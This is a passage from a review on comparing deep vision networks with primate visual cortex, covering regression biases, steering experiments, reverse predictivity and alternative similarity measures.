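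They also tested how much factorization matters in the neural recordings. They rotated the average responses to the different objects so that these overlapped with the directions in which responses to a single object vary. The rotation left the amount of variance within and between objects unchanged, yet a classifier became much worse at identifying the objects from V4 or IT responses. This is direct evidence that factorization helps a classifier read out object identity, but they acknowledge that the evidence linking factorization to neural prediction is "primarily correlative".

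Factorization and effective dimensionality are also related. Two randomly chosen subspaces overlap less in a space with more dimensions, so high-dimensional networks tend to have more factorization by default.

### Does selecting on scores only rediscover the biases of regression?

If a network can score well by having many dimensions, a high score may reflect what suits regression more than what the brain does. In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) make this argument against the whole approach. They say the field never agreed on what makes a network a good model of the brain, adopted neural predictivity as a stand-in, and then overfitted to it. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

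They first describe a case in which the most predictive networks conflicted with key properties of the neural circuit they were meant to model. They attribute such failures to the implicit biases of linear regression, which do not necessarily favor networks that resemble the brain. The companion position paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, concludes that regression scores may not be enough to understand the brain. The workshop version calls for a more pluralistic approach.

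Regression is biased toward directions with large eigenvalues, so a network whose eigenvalues happen to suit the number of training images has an advantage unrelated to the brain. Researchers who compare hundreds of networks and keep the best might find that these share a certain eigenspectrum and mistake it for a principle of visual cortex.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) reply to this kind of criticism in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. They propose judging a network by whether it is as similar to a brain as another brain is. Feather was also a lead author of the survey of 32 networks.

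One reply is that researchers have not managed to drive up the scores, which have levelled off or even fallen. The largest gains came from real advances in machine vision, such as deeper networks and better self-supervised training. This shows that the scores are hard to game, but it does not quite answer the objection, because a measure can be a poor guide to the brain whether or not it keeps rising.

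They also point out that regression usually agrees with measures that involve no fitting, such as RSA, about which kinds of network are better. This agreement is evidence that the results don't depend on one method, but it is weaker evidence if the methods share a bias, and RSA also gives more weight to directions with large variance. Elmoznino and Bonner found their relation with both regression and RSA.

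Their most specific reply concerns effective dimensionality. If regression simply rewarded high effective dimensionality, models with more of it should score higher everywhere. Feather and colleagues cite studies of human visual and auditory cortex where this does not hold, along with the main result of Canatar and colleagues. They also cite an earlier paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, in which a simple recurrent network had low effective dimensionality but predicted the neurons well. Finally, they question whether high dimensionality would be an artefact at all, since a brain may need it to support many kinds of behaviour.

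The theory partly supports them, since a good score also requires alignment with the neural responses. But a network can align well by representing a great many directions, so good alignment does not show that its design resembles the brain's.

Feather and colleagues add that on many datasets networks still predict a brain less well than another brain does, so the networks cannot have overfitted to all the available data. This argument is weaker for the IT recordings, where networks already reach about 90% of the consistency between animals. Feather and colleagues recommend moving to other recordings.

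On balance, the evidence does not fit the strong version of the critique, that scores reflect only the properties of regression. The universal half of a network's dimensions predicts better than an equally large model-specific half, so content makes a difference. Swapping eigenvalues between trained and untrained networks also indicated that training improves IT prediction mainly through better alignment. A weaker version of the critique still holds, because a high score is compatible with several explanations, some of which have little to do with how the brain works.

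### Why these correlations do not identify a cause

Effective dimensionality, universality and factorization all correlate with neural prediction, and they may well correlate with one another. Training on varied photographs probably increases all three. Elmoznino and Bonner found higher effective dimensionality in trained networks than in untrained ones, and in networks trained on varied images than in those trained only on indoor scenes. Lindsey and Issa found more factorization after training, and Mahner and colleagues found that the least universal networks were those trained on a narrow task.

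Some general quality of the features could therefore produce all of these results. If that quality correlated at 0.86 with both universality and IT prediction, universality and IT prediction would correlate at 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86) without either affecting the other. Lindsey and Issa controlled for classification performance, but this removes the problem only if classification performance is a good measure of that quality. It probably is not, since the best classifiers are no longer the best models of IT.

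The surveys also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. The 568 stages come from 46 networks, about 12 stages each, and neighbouring stages of one network have similar features. Many of the networks share an architecture or a training set, so a chance property of the ResNet family or of ImageNet would show up in hundreds of data points.

The third difficulty is that the regression's predictions may not depend on effective dimensionality. Rescaling a network's principal components to equal variance raises its effective dimensionality to the maximum, and another linear transformation could place pose and identity at right angles. Neither change affects the predictions if the regression has no penalty and more training images than features. Elmoznino and Bonner had up to 1,000 features and 2,880 training images in each fold, so their scores depended on the eigenvalues only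 because they limited the regression to 25 PLS components. High-dimensional networks may have scored better because their eigenvalues suited that limit, or because their features contained more of the information in IT. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the eigenvalues and the information separately, for instance by training networks toward a chosen eigenspectrum.

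## Experiments that change a representation deliberately

The surveys compared finished networks, which differ in many ways at once. A few groups have instead deliberately changed a representation while holding something else fixed, such as the network's outputs, its architecture or the neural recordings. What the result means depends on what they hold fixed. If a network's predictivity score changes while its outputs stay the same, then networks that behave alike can have unequal scores. The near-ties on Brain-Score raise a different question, whether networks with equal scores can have different geometries. Answering it requires an experiment that holds the score fixed or nearly fixed.

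### Why the outputs leave the features free

A network's later layers can cancel changes to its features. In the toy network with two dogs and a truck, tripling the second unit's activations changes the geometry of the representation, but the outputs stay the same if we also divide that unit's outgoing weights by three.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much freedom of this kind exists in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Such a network computes W₂W₁x from an input x, and its hidden features are W₁x. W₂ can undo any invertible change to W₁, just as regression weights can. The hidden layer can also carry information that W₂ ignores or cancels. The hidden Gram matrix can therefore take almost any form unless something else constrains the weights. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden responses to a set of items in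 the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. They rearranged the hidden responses of a nonlinear handwritten-digit classifier in a similar way without changing its predicted classes.

They also used regression to predict one linear network's hidden features from another's. How well this worked depended only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function, and more on whether their features included information irrelevant to the task. Networks with this information predicted others well, but networks without it could not predict those that had it. Good linear prediction is therefore weak evidence that two systems compute the same function.

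Braun and colleagues offer a reason why real networks' features don't usually form elephants. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the output should be 4. Each weight multiplies any error in the other, so small random errors in the weights add an expected squared error proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 17 for weights of 1 and 4 but only 8 for weights of 2 and 2. In the linear networks they studied, all the solutions that best tolerate such errors have the same Gram matrix. Neither tolerance to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data restricts the geometry in this way. If ordinary training favours small or error-tolerant weights, it could make networks' geometries similar even though the task does not require them to be.

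### Moving a trained network while its outputs stay nearly fixed

Huang and colleagues explored this freedom in large vision networks with a method they call Hessian null space continuation. They start from a trained network with weights θ₀ and measure how far new weights θ change its outputs on a fixed set of images:

L(θ) = ½ × average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

Here f_θ(x) is the list of the network's scores for the possible classes of image x. L is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero. A small change δ in the weights raises L by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The outputs change quickly when the weights move along an eigenvector of H with a large eigenvalue, and hardly change when the eigenvalue is near zero. Large networks have a great many of these flat directions.

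The method takes a small step along the flat directions. These directions are only approximately flat, and only near the current weights, so the method then takes a few ordinary gradient steps to bring L back down. If L still exceeds a preset ceiling, the method rejects the step, shortens the next one and recalculates the flat directions. Hundreds of rounds can change the features a great deal while keeping the outputs close to the originals.

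The researchers can also steer the walk to raise or lower a quantity such as a similarity score. They calculate the quantity's gradient and divide its component along each eigenvector by 1 + λ/μ, where λ is the eigenvalue and μ is a cutoff. Components along flat directions barely change, while a component whose eigenvalue is 100 times the cutoff shrinks to about 1% of its original size.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues steered a ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, away from its original features while holding its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of scenes. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. But the new features became less similar to the original ones, as measured by CKA, than an untrained network's features are. They used the highest CKA between any pair of layers, so the drop can't be explained by the network moving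 its old features to a different layer. The drop also appeared on photographs outside the set of 512.

Damage to the network cannot explain the change either. Adding random noise to the weights instead, enough to reduce accuracy by the same amount, left the CKA above 0.98. The altered networks also agreed with the original on individual images about as well as networks made by repeating the original's last stage of training with a different random seed.

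The same method can make two networks' representations more similar. Steering the ViT-S toward a larger transformer, ViT-B, raised their average CKA from 0.78 to 0.96, while about nine in ten of the ViT-S's predictions on new ImageNet photographs stayed the same. The similarity between two trained networks therefore depends partly on which of many nearly equivalent sets of weights each one reached.

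These results show that networks can produce nearly equal outputs with very different representational geometries. The experiments did not use neural recordings, so they do not show what happens to the predictivity score.

### Steering the IT score

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues steered networks to predict the IT recordings by Majaj, Hong and colleagues better or worse. Brain-Score's PLS procedure is awkward to differentiate, so they used a simpler score for steering. They projected the features onto 64 principal components of the original network, fitted a ridge regression on half of the steering images, and correlated its predictions with the recorded responses to the other half. They then evaluated the steered networks with the PLS procedure.

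One experiment steered the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, to lower or raise its score for predicting inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Its IT score was 0.618 when steered down and 0.719 when steered up. Steering a ViT-S, the lowest scorer of the seven architectures compared, gave scores from 0.546 to 0.627 on images not used for the steering. Both ranges are wider than the spread of about 0.074 among the seven architectures without steering. Both steered networks kept at least 94% of their original classifications.

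On these figures, the weakest network scored slightly higher when steered up than the strongest did when steered down. Damage to the networks could explain the lower scores but not the higher ones, since the strongest network scored above all seven when steered up.

However, the steering used IT data, and the leading network's range of 0.101 was measured on the same images and recording sites, so part of that range probably reflects a fit to their noise. Cross-validation does not remove this problem, because the responses used as test data had already shaped the features during the walk. On images and sites not used in the steering, the range fell to 0.039. The ViT-S range of 0.081 was measured on new images but not new sites, which is an easier test than changing both.

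A range of 0.039 is large for a benchmark on which leading networks often differ by 0.01 or 0.02, but it is only about half the range across architectures. That comparison is imprecise because the range across architectures depends on which seven networks the researchers chose and comes from the pooled data, not from the unseen images and sites alone.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a network's score depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions its training reached. The experiment shows that such solutions exist near a trained network, but not that ordinary training reaches them. Steering is designed to find extremes, and independently trained networks resembled the original ViT-S more than the steered versions did. Scoring the same architecture after many training runs with different random seeds would show how much of this range of scores occurs in practice.

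How the features changed is also unclear. PLS favours high-variance directions, so a network could score higher by amplifying patterns it already shared with IT. Or the steered features could contain patterns that no linear combination of the old ones could produce. An unpenalized regression with more training images than features would distinguish these cases, because rescaling the features doesn't change its predictions.

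The experiment kept the outputs nearly fixed and let the score vary, so it shows that scores can differ even when outputs are nearly the same. Only the results for V1, V2 and V4 come close to holding a score fixed, since predictions of those areas hardly changed while those of IT did. These results are weak evidence that equal scores can hide different features, because each area's score comes from one chosen stage of the network. If the earlier areas use earlier stages, the steering may have left those stages almost unchanged.

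The method could address the question directly, because the walk can preserve any differentiable quantity. Researchers could hold a network's predictions of IT responses fixed while minimizing the CKA between its features and the original ones.

### Training toward a steeper eigenspectrum

Training networks toward a chosen eigenspectrum is one way to test whether eigenvalues explain the link between dimensionality and IT prediction, and Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) did so in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet50s with the self-supervised method SimCLR and added a penalty to the training objective:

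s × |α − α_target|

The exponent α describes how steeply the eigenvalues fall, with the nth roughly proportional to n^(−α), and s is the strength of the penalty. The researchers estimated α from the 5th to 15th principal components for each batch of images, at a single stage near the start of the network's last group of layers. All the targets were steeper than the unpenalized network's eigenspectrum. The architecture, training images and evaluation stayed the same, but the network's outputs and scores could change.

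The penalty worked as intended, and effective dimensionality fell as α rose. At a penalty strength of 3, reverse predictivity (how well IT responses predict the network's units) rose from 12% of the explainable variance to 29% in the networks with the steepest eigenspectra.

Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but their summary figures suggest it was sizable. Their combined index, the harmonic mean of forward and reverse predictivity, rose from about 20% to 31%, while reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. Together, these figures imply that forward predictivity fell from about 60% to about 33%. They are rounded medians, so the 60% is very approximate, but even allowing for rounding, the implied loss is about ten percentage points or more.

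The penalty may have lowered forward predictivity for reasons other than the steeper eigenspectrum. Networks with similar exponents predicted IT less well when the penalty was stronger, and forward predictivity followed the strength of the penalty more closely than the exponent. A strong penalty competes with the SimCLR objective, so it could make the features worse in ways unrelated to their eigenvalues.

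The rise in reverse predictivity is easier to attribute to the eigenspectrum, or to something that changes with it, because the rise appeared among networks trained with the same penalty strength. The penalty alone does not produce the rise, since penalized networks whose exponents stayed close to the original one had lower reverse predictivity than the unpenalized network.

That gain could have come from the network's units varying in fewer ways, which makes them easier to predict from a few neurons, rather than from the features becoming more like those of IT. In an extreme case, if every unit only distinguished animals from everything else, a handful of IT sites could predict them all. The index also kept rising beyond an exponent of about 1, the value reported for visual cortex, which suggests that matching the brain's eigenspectrum did not cause the improvement.

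The most useful comparison for the question of equal scores is among networks trained with the same penalty strength. Their forward predictivity varied comparatively little, while their exponents, effective dimensionality and reverse predictivity differed substantially. This comes close to demonstrating that similar scores can accompany different geometries in trained networks, but the demonstration isn't exact because the researchers did not match the networks' forward scores.

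The study also used only one architecture, one training method, one stage and one set of recordings. The researchers trained on 80,000 ImageNet photographs, 80 per category, compared with about 1.3 million in the full training set. Since predictivity scores rise with the amount of training data, the results may not apply to the leading networks. Evaluating only the penalized stage could also exaggerate the loss in forward predictivity, because Brain-Score could use another stage that still predicts IT well.

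In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) reduced effective dimensionality differently. They arranged a network's units on a simulated sheet of cortex and added a training objective that gives neighbouring units similar weights. Networks with smoother maps had lower effective dimensionality, and differences in accuracy did not explain this. One of their ResNet18s reached an average Brain-Score of 0.57 in IT, against 0.43 for an earlier network with a similar spatial layout. But the earlier network was trained with SimCLR and the new one with category labels, so the difference in score cannot be attributed to spatial organization or dimensionality.

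### Optimizing artificial data to resemble neural recordings

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) used no network. They started with artificial data, a table of random numbers the same size as a set of neural recordings, and repeatedly adjusted its entries to raise a similarity score between the two. The recordings and the measure stayed fixed, and the artificial data could take any form. As the score rose, the researchers checked how well a linear classifier could read task information from the artificial data.

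The five datasets all came from monkeys and included the IT recordings of Majaj, Hong and colleagues and the texture recordings from V1 and V2. The clearest failures came from the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements, in monkeys that had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. A classifier was used to decode which of the two the monkey was attending to. CKA and unpenalized regression without held-out data both came close to 1 before this could be decoded as accurately from the artificial data as from the neurons. Ridge regression with cross-validation had the same problem at some penalty strengths.

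The recordings compared with themselves would score exactly 1, so the artificial data scored almost as high as the real neurons, even though it lacked information that the neurons carried. A high score therefore does not guarantee that two representations contain the same information.

For unpenalized regression, the shape of the data is part of the reason. The frontal eye field dataset has 462 rows (42 conditions at 11 time points) and 278 columns. If the regression is fitted and tested on the same rows, 278 columns of random numbers would explain about 60% of the variance. In the IT dataset, with 3,200 images and 168 sites, random numbers would explain only about 5%. The result is therefore a warning about regression without held-out data more than about Brain-Score, which always tests on held-out images.

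CKA scored high for a different reason. Cloos and colleagues replaced one principal component of the recordings with noise of the same variance and derived how much each measure should fall. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the recordings' Gram matrix and component k is the one replaced, CKA drops to about

Σ_{i≠k} λ_i² / Σ λ_i²

Squaring the eigenvalues makes small components nearly irrelevant. They compared this with the angular Procrustes score, which rotates one set of responses to match the other as closely as possible, without stretching it, and converts the remaining angle to a number between 0 and 1. It drops to about

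1 − (2/π) arccos( Σ_{i≠k} λ_i / Σ λ_i )

Suppose one component of a representation holds 90% of the variance and another holds 10%. Replacing the smaller one with noise lowers CKA only to 0.99 but lowers the angular Procrustes score to 0.71. CKA would stay close to 1 even if the smaller component held the information that matters for a task.

The optimizations followed the same pattern. The artificial data matched the largest principal component first, and matching the smaller ones took a much higher score under CKA than under angular Procrustes. This was also true for the IT recordings. Random data with the same variances as the neural components gave nearly the same curves, so the order depended mainly on how variance was spread across components rather than on what the neurons represented.

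The threshold for a good score also varied by measure and dataset. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, scores on six measures ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 at the point where the artificial data carried most of the task information. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to reach that point in the prefrontal recordings, but recordings from the frontal eye field required a score above 0.8.

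Optimizing two measures at once gives the most direct evidence that representations with the same score can differ in geometry. Cloos and colleagues optimized artificial data toward many pairs of target scores and recorded which pairs it could reach. For the frontal eye field recordings, data that scored 0.9 on unpenalized regression could have a wide range of angular Procrustes scores, but an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a regression score above 0.9. When they used cross-validated ridge regression instead, the two scores could vary independently.

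The theory predicts this gap for unpenalized regression, because stretching the features changes the angular Procrustes score but not the regression score. The result for ridge regression is more relevant to the usual benchmarks, but it comes from a small dataset outside the ventral stream. The artificial data also did not have to be anything a network could compute from images. Trained networks have far less freedom, so their geometries may differ much less at a given score than those of the artificial data did.

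## Other measures applied to the same kind of recordings

Researchers can also leave trained networks unchanged and look for hidden differences between them with a second measure of similarity to the brain. Every measure ignores something, so networks that tie on forward predictivity may score differently on another measure. The similarity between two monkeys is a useful standard for judging these scores. If two monkeys are no more alike on a measure than a monkey and a network, a low score is no reason to reject the network.

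### Predicting the network from the neurons

Forward predictivity doesn't measure what a network represents beyond the features needed to predict the neurons, because the regression can give other features a weight of zero. For example, a network might have two uncorrelated units, one that responds to animals and one that responds to watermarks in the corner of a photograph. If the recorded neurons respond only to animals, this network and a network with only the animal unit both predict them perfectly. Regression in the other direction, from neurons to units, distinguishes the two networks. The neurons explain all the variance in the one-unit network, but only half the variance, averaged across units, in the two-unit network.

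Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar applied this idea to IT in *Reverse Predictivity*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. In her talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reasons that because one primate's brain can predict another's, a fully brain-like model should have a similarly symmetric relation with the brain.

According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 natural or naturalistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces, chairs and planes. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference abstract on the same project, reports 288 recording sites across IT in two macaques. The monkeys performed 45 discrimination tasks, which is the number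 of possible pairs among ten objects.

Networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50% of the variance in IT, but they often contained many units that the IT responses could not predict. The responses of each of the two monkeys predicted the other's about equally well.

*Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (2026), a code submission, added a version of the reverse test to Brain-Score. AlexNet scored only 0.10 on it with the older IT recordings by Majaj, Hong and colleagues.

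Muzellec and Kar found that reverse predictivity also depends on the dimensionality of a network's features, its training objective and its robustness to adversarial images. Kostousov and colleagues chose SimCLR for their retraining experiment because the gap between forward and reverse scores is especially large in networks trained by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match different views of the same image. The usual forward score does not show this difference, because supervised and self-supervised networks approach the same plateau in forward predictivity. Dodaro (2026, *CIAN Seminars*) reports from Muzellec's talk that greater capacity and optimization for a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity, while training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks avoided the decline.

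The reverse score has weaknesses too. It averages over units, so it depends on how many units carry each kind of information. If the network in the example had nine copies of its animal unit, its average would rise from 50% to 90%, although it would represent nothing new. The average also weights every unit equally, however little its activity varies, so many weak, idiosyncratic units can lower the score a lot while barely affecting the representational geometry.

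### Common and unique units

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique". In the conference abstract, they compared the best-predicted tenth of each network's units with the worst-predicted tenth. The best-predicted units had a higher CKA than the network's units as a whole, and the worst-predicted units had a lower one. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had selected the units for how well they matched IT.

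The link to behaviour is stronger evidence because behaviour played no part in selecting the units. Data from eighty people on how hard each image was had a reliability of 0.89. The best units predicted human and macaque performance more accurately than the worst units did across object categories. The asymmetry between best and worst units appeared in a vision transformer, a ResNet, an Inception network and AlexNet.

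Muzellec and Kar similarly found that the IT sites best predicted by another monkey's IT were also better at predicting human behaviour. Predictability from another brain therefore seems to be a sign of useful object information in any population of neurons or network units. Some of a monkey's own sites are hard to predict from another monkey, so poor predictability alone does not make a network unit unlike the brain. However, some of those sites may be hard to predict only because they are noisy, which is not a problem for network units.

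### Are a few hundred neurons enough?

A network stage can have many thousands of units, and 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT. Perhaps IT as a whole could predict the "unique" units, and the recordings include too few sites to show it. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, also name the sampling of neurons as a possible limitation of predicting a model from a brain.

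The monkey-to-monkey comparison is the main control because it uses similarly small samples and shows no asymmetry. But it establishes only that a few hundred sites are enough to predict the responses of other neurons. Network units may be harder to predict if their responses vary mostly in ways that are weak in IT.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose some pattern across the images accounts for a share f of the variance at each of Q recording sites, and the rest of each site's response is unrelated to that of the other sites. The best linear combination of the sites then recovers this share of the pattern:

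Qf / (Qf + 1 − f)

150 sites can recover 94% of a pattern that accounts for 10% of the variance, but only 13% of one that accounts for 0.1%. Recovering 90% of the weaker pattern would take about 9,000 sites. Missing it hardly affects predictions of another monkey's neurons, since it accounts for only 0.1% of their variance too. But a network unit that responds mainly to this pattern would look unpredictable from the 150 sites, even though IT represents the pattern.

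Even in that case, the network and IT would differ in how strongly they represent the pattern. The low reverse score would reflect this real difference in geometry, not information missing from the brain. According to York University, Muzellec concludes that the models "rely on internal components that the brain does not appear to use". A linear regression from a few hundred sites cannot establish that, because the brain could represent the same information weakly, in a nonlinear form or outside the recorded part of IT.

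Noise in the recordings adds to the problem. In forward prediction, the responses being predicted are noisy, so researchers can correct the score with a noise ceiling. In reverse prediction, the noise is in the predictors, and the network units being predicted have none. The Brain-Score version therefore estimates a ceiling of 0.88 from the consistency of the neural responses. This correction changes a score of 0.10 by only about 0.01. But average consistency mostly reflects the strong patterns in the data, so the correction probably understates how much noise obscures the weak ones.

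Kostousov and colleagues more than doubled their network's reverse score with the same 168 sites by retraining it toward a steeper eigenspectrum, so the number of sites does not set a fixed limit on the score. However, the retrained networks also varied along fewer directions, which would raise the score if the sample of neurons were too small.

Muzellec's released analyses, listed in *Software & Code*, include reliability estimates and comparisons between networks. Comparing networks can be a strong control if the predicting network is limited to a few hundred units. If so few units predicted most units of another network, it would be hard to attribute the low scores for IT to the number of sites. Plotting the reverse score against the number of sites would also help, because a curve still rising at 288 sites would mean that more neurons could explain more units.

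The monkeys' task may also affect both scores. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares 38 networks with recordings from 155 sites in one monkey and 109 in the other, for the same 1,320 images. The monkeys either viewed the images passively or had to discriminate the objects in them. The networks' alignment with IT was lower during the discrimination task. The researchers had expected the opposite, since the networks had also learned to recognize objects.

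### Maps that relate one animal to another

Reverse predictivity uses the same kind of linear map as the standard score, but in the opposite direction. Thobani and colleagues also ask which kind of map to use. They propose the inter-animal transform class, which they define as the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For example, matching each neuron to exactly one other neuron is stricter than allowing any linear combination. If a network resembles the animals as closely as they resemble one another, mapping between the network and an animal should not require a more flexible set of functions than mapping between two animals.

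The same idea explains why the mapping is done in both directions. Any animal in the population can be the source or the target of the mapping, so a network must work in both roles to count as a member of that population. A network with many features that the animals lack may predict their responses well but will fail as a target.

Thobani and colleagues compared several existing types of map and one new one, rather than searching all possible maps, to find which best predicted responses in the same brain area of another subject while distinguishing between different areas. The strictest type was soft matching, which pairs individual neurons by how well their responses correlate. Unlike one-to-one matching, it can divide a neuron's match among several others, so the two populations can differ in size. Ridge regression was the most familiar type.

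A new map called Zippering accounts for the nonlinearity that turns a neuron's input into its firing rate. It approximately undoes the nonlinearity in the source animal, applies a linear map, and then applies a nonlinearity again to predict the target animal's firing rates. The idea came from simulated networks, where the inputs to the nonlinearity were almost linearly related across networks but the outputs were less so.

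The biological tests were in mice and humans, not macaques. The mouse data came from 31 animals and six brain areas, with responses to 118 visual stimuli averaged over 50 trials. Soft matching was worst at predicting responses in other mice, ridge regression was much better, and Zippering was better still. The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 images in seven visual areas. Ridge regression predicted the human responses best, and Zippering did not noticeably improve on it. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinearity.

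Thobani and colleagues used the human data to compare versions of a topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), which learns to place units with similar responses near each other on a simulated sheet of cortex. The versions differed in a parameter that sets how strongly training favours this arrangement. Ridge regression from the networks to the higher ventral stream hardly separated the versions, but regression from the brain to the networks did. Versions with parameter values of 0.25 and 0.5 did best, ahead of networks with no spatial training. Soft matching and comparisons with the layout of visual cortex had already favoured the version at 0.25.

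The two-way regression also separated a ResNet, AlexNet and two transformers more clearly than soft matching did. In mice, soft matching separated four candidate networks more strongly than the other maps did when predicting the brain from the networks, but less strongly when predicting the networks from the brain. Averaged over both directions, the maps separated the networks about equally well.

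Better separation is useful only if it reflects a relevant difference. The TopoNets study found that topographic training tends to lower effective dimensionality, and a network with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from brain activity. The TDANN's high reverse score might therefore be partly due to its lower dimensionality. But if that were the whole explanation, the strongest spatial training should have given the best scores, and the best scores came from training of intermediate strength.

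### Comparing decisions image by image

Decision variable correlation compares a representation with the brain using only the information a classifier would use to tell two categories apart. It ignores the many possible differences that don't affect object recognition. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, applied it to the object recordings by Majaj, Hong and colleagues, which cover eight categories with 400 images each.

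One measure starts with a pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, and reduces a monkey's responses to 25 principal components. A linear discriminant analysis then finds the axis that best separates the two categories. An image's position on this axis is its decision variable. An obvious car lies far toward one end, and a car that looks somewhat like a chair lies near the middle. The measure repeats these steps for a second monkey or a network and correlates the two sets of positions within each category. The final value is an average over all the categories and pairs.

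Correlating within categories matters because any two good classifiers separate the cars from the chairs. A correlation over all the images would therefore be high even if the classifiers disagreed completely about which cars look like chairs.

To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons (for a monkey) or units (for a network) into two halves and calculate the decision variables from each half. They then divide the geometric mean of the correlations between the two observers by the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of the same observer. If a monkey and a network correlate at 0.30, and the halves correlate at 0.50 in the monkey and 0.80 in the network, the corrected value is 0.30/√(0.50 × 0.80), or 0.47.

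| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys, V4 and IT combined | 0.57 |
| Two monkeys, V4 only | 0.63 |
| Two monkeys, IT only | 0.41 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

The networks were about half as consistent with the monkeys as the monkeys were with each other. Among the 43 ImageNet networks, those with higher accuracy tended to agree less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The networks' values were fairly close, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so this measure separates networks from monkeys more clearly than it separates networks from one another.

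Networks that agreed equally well with the monkeys could still disagree with each other. Standard networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were, and networks from the same family were more alike than networks from different families. The adversarially trained networks agreed closely among themselves, at 0.69, but much less with standard networks. Yet both groups agreed with the monkeys about equally (0.27 and 0.29). These similar scores hid differences in how the networks represent information that a classifier would use. This fits the earlier comparison of two ResNet50s, where adversarial training changed the geometry of the error in V4 and IT but hardly changed its size.

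The negative relation with accuracy is less certain. Qian and colleagues always used features from a network's penultimate stage, whereas most forward scores come from the best stage. The last stages of very accurate networks may be more specialized for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so an earlier stage might agree better with the monkeys. The gap between networks and monkeys could also be much smaller for IT alone than the combined value of 0.57 suggests, because the monkeys agreed with each other at only 0.41 in IT.

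The data come from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each. A classifier applied to the recordings made the "decisions", since the monkeys viewed the images passively.

Qian and colleagues also compared their method with Cohen's kappa, a common measure of how often two observers make the same errors beyond chance. Earlier studies with kappa found that networks agree with each other far more than with people. But a difference in accuracy between the observers limits kappa. For a difference d, kappa is at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.45 when one observer is 30 percentage points more accurate. Biases toward certain answers, by contrast, raise kappa. When Qian and colleagues used classifiers trained in the same way for the networks and the monkeys, kappa averaged 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. With these classifiers, kappa and their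 own method gave largely similar results.

### Limiting the number of units per neuron

The usual regression can combine thousands of units to predict one neuron. Yerxa and colleagues tested how well networks predict neurons with far fewer units. For each neuron, they used lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero, to select a subset of 5 to 1,000 units. They then fitted a ridge regression to that subset alone.

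One study compared AlexNets trained in different ways, including its own layer-by-layer model, with an untrained AlexNet. Trained and untrained networks were generally easier to tell apart when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the untrained network predicted neurons almost as well as the network trained on object categories only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron. In V2, the networks differed mainly in how well their best few units predicted a neuron, and adding units improved all the networks' predictions by similar amounts. The layer-by-layer model kept its advantage in V1, V2 and V4 when the number of units was limited.

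So an untrained network's respectable score in V1 comes partly from combining many units, none of which responds much like the neuron. Sparse regression can detect this because it depends on how information is divided among units, which the Gram matrix does not show. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and one of them responds exactly like a neuron. In a second network, a rotation spreads this unit's signal evenly over all 100 units. The two networks have the same Gram matrix and the same ridge score. But five units of the first network can predict the neuron perfectly, while any five units of the second explain 5% of its variance, a correlation of 0.22.

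Whether the first network is a better model of the brain depends on whether individual neurons have a special role in the brain's code. Thobani and colleagues cite evidence that some tuning curves recur across subjects, so mixing neurons arbitrarily would lose something. Comparing monkeys with each other would show how many neurons from one animal are needed to predict a neuron in another, but Yerxa and colleagues compared neurons only with networks, so it is unclear how sparse a good model's predictions should be.

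They also split the scores by type of image. For V1 and V2, they separated the synthetic textures from the noise images made by scrambling those textures. For V4, they used recordings by Lieber and colleagues of 211 isolated neurons responding to 480 images, which ranged from intact photographs to versions turned entirely into texture. An algorithm had scrambled the photographs within windows of different sizes while preserving certain image statistics in each window.

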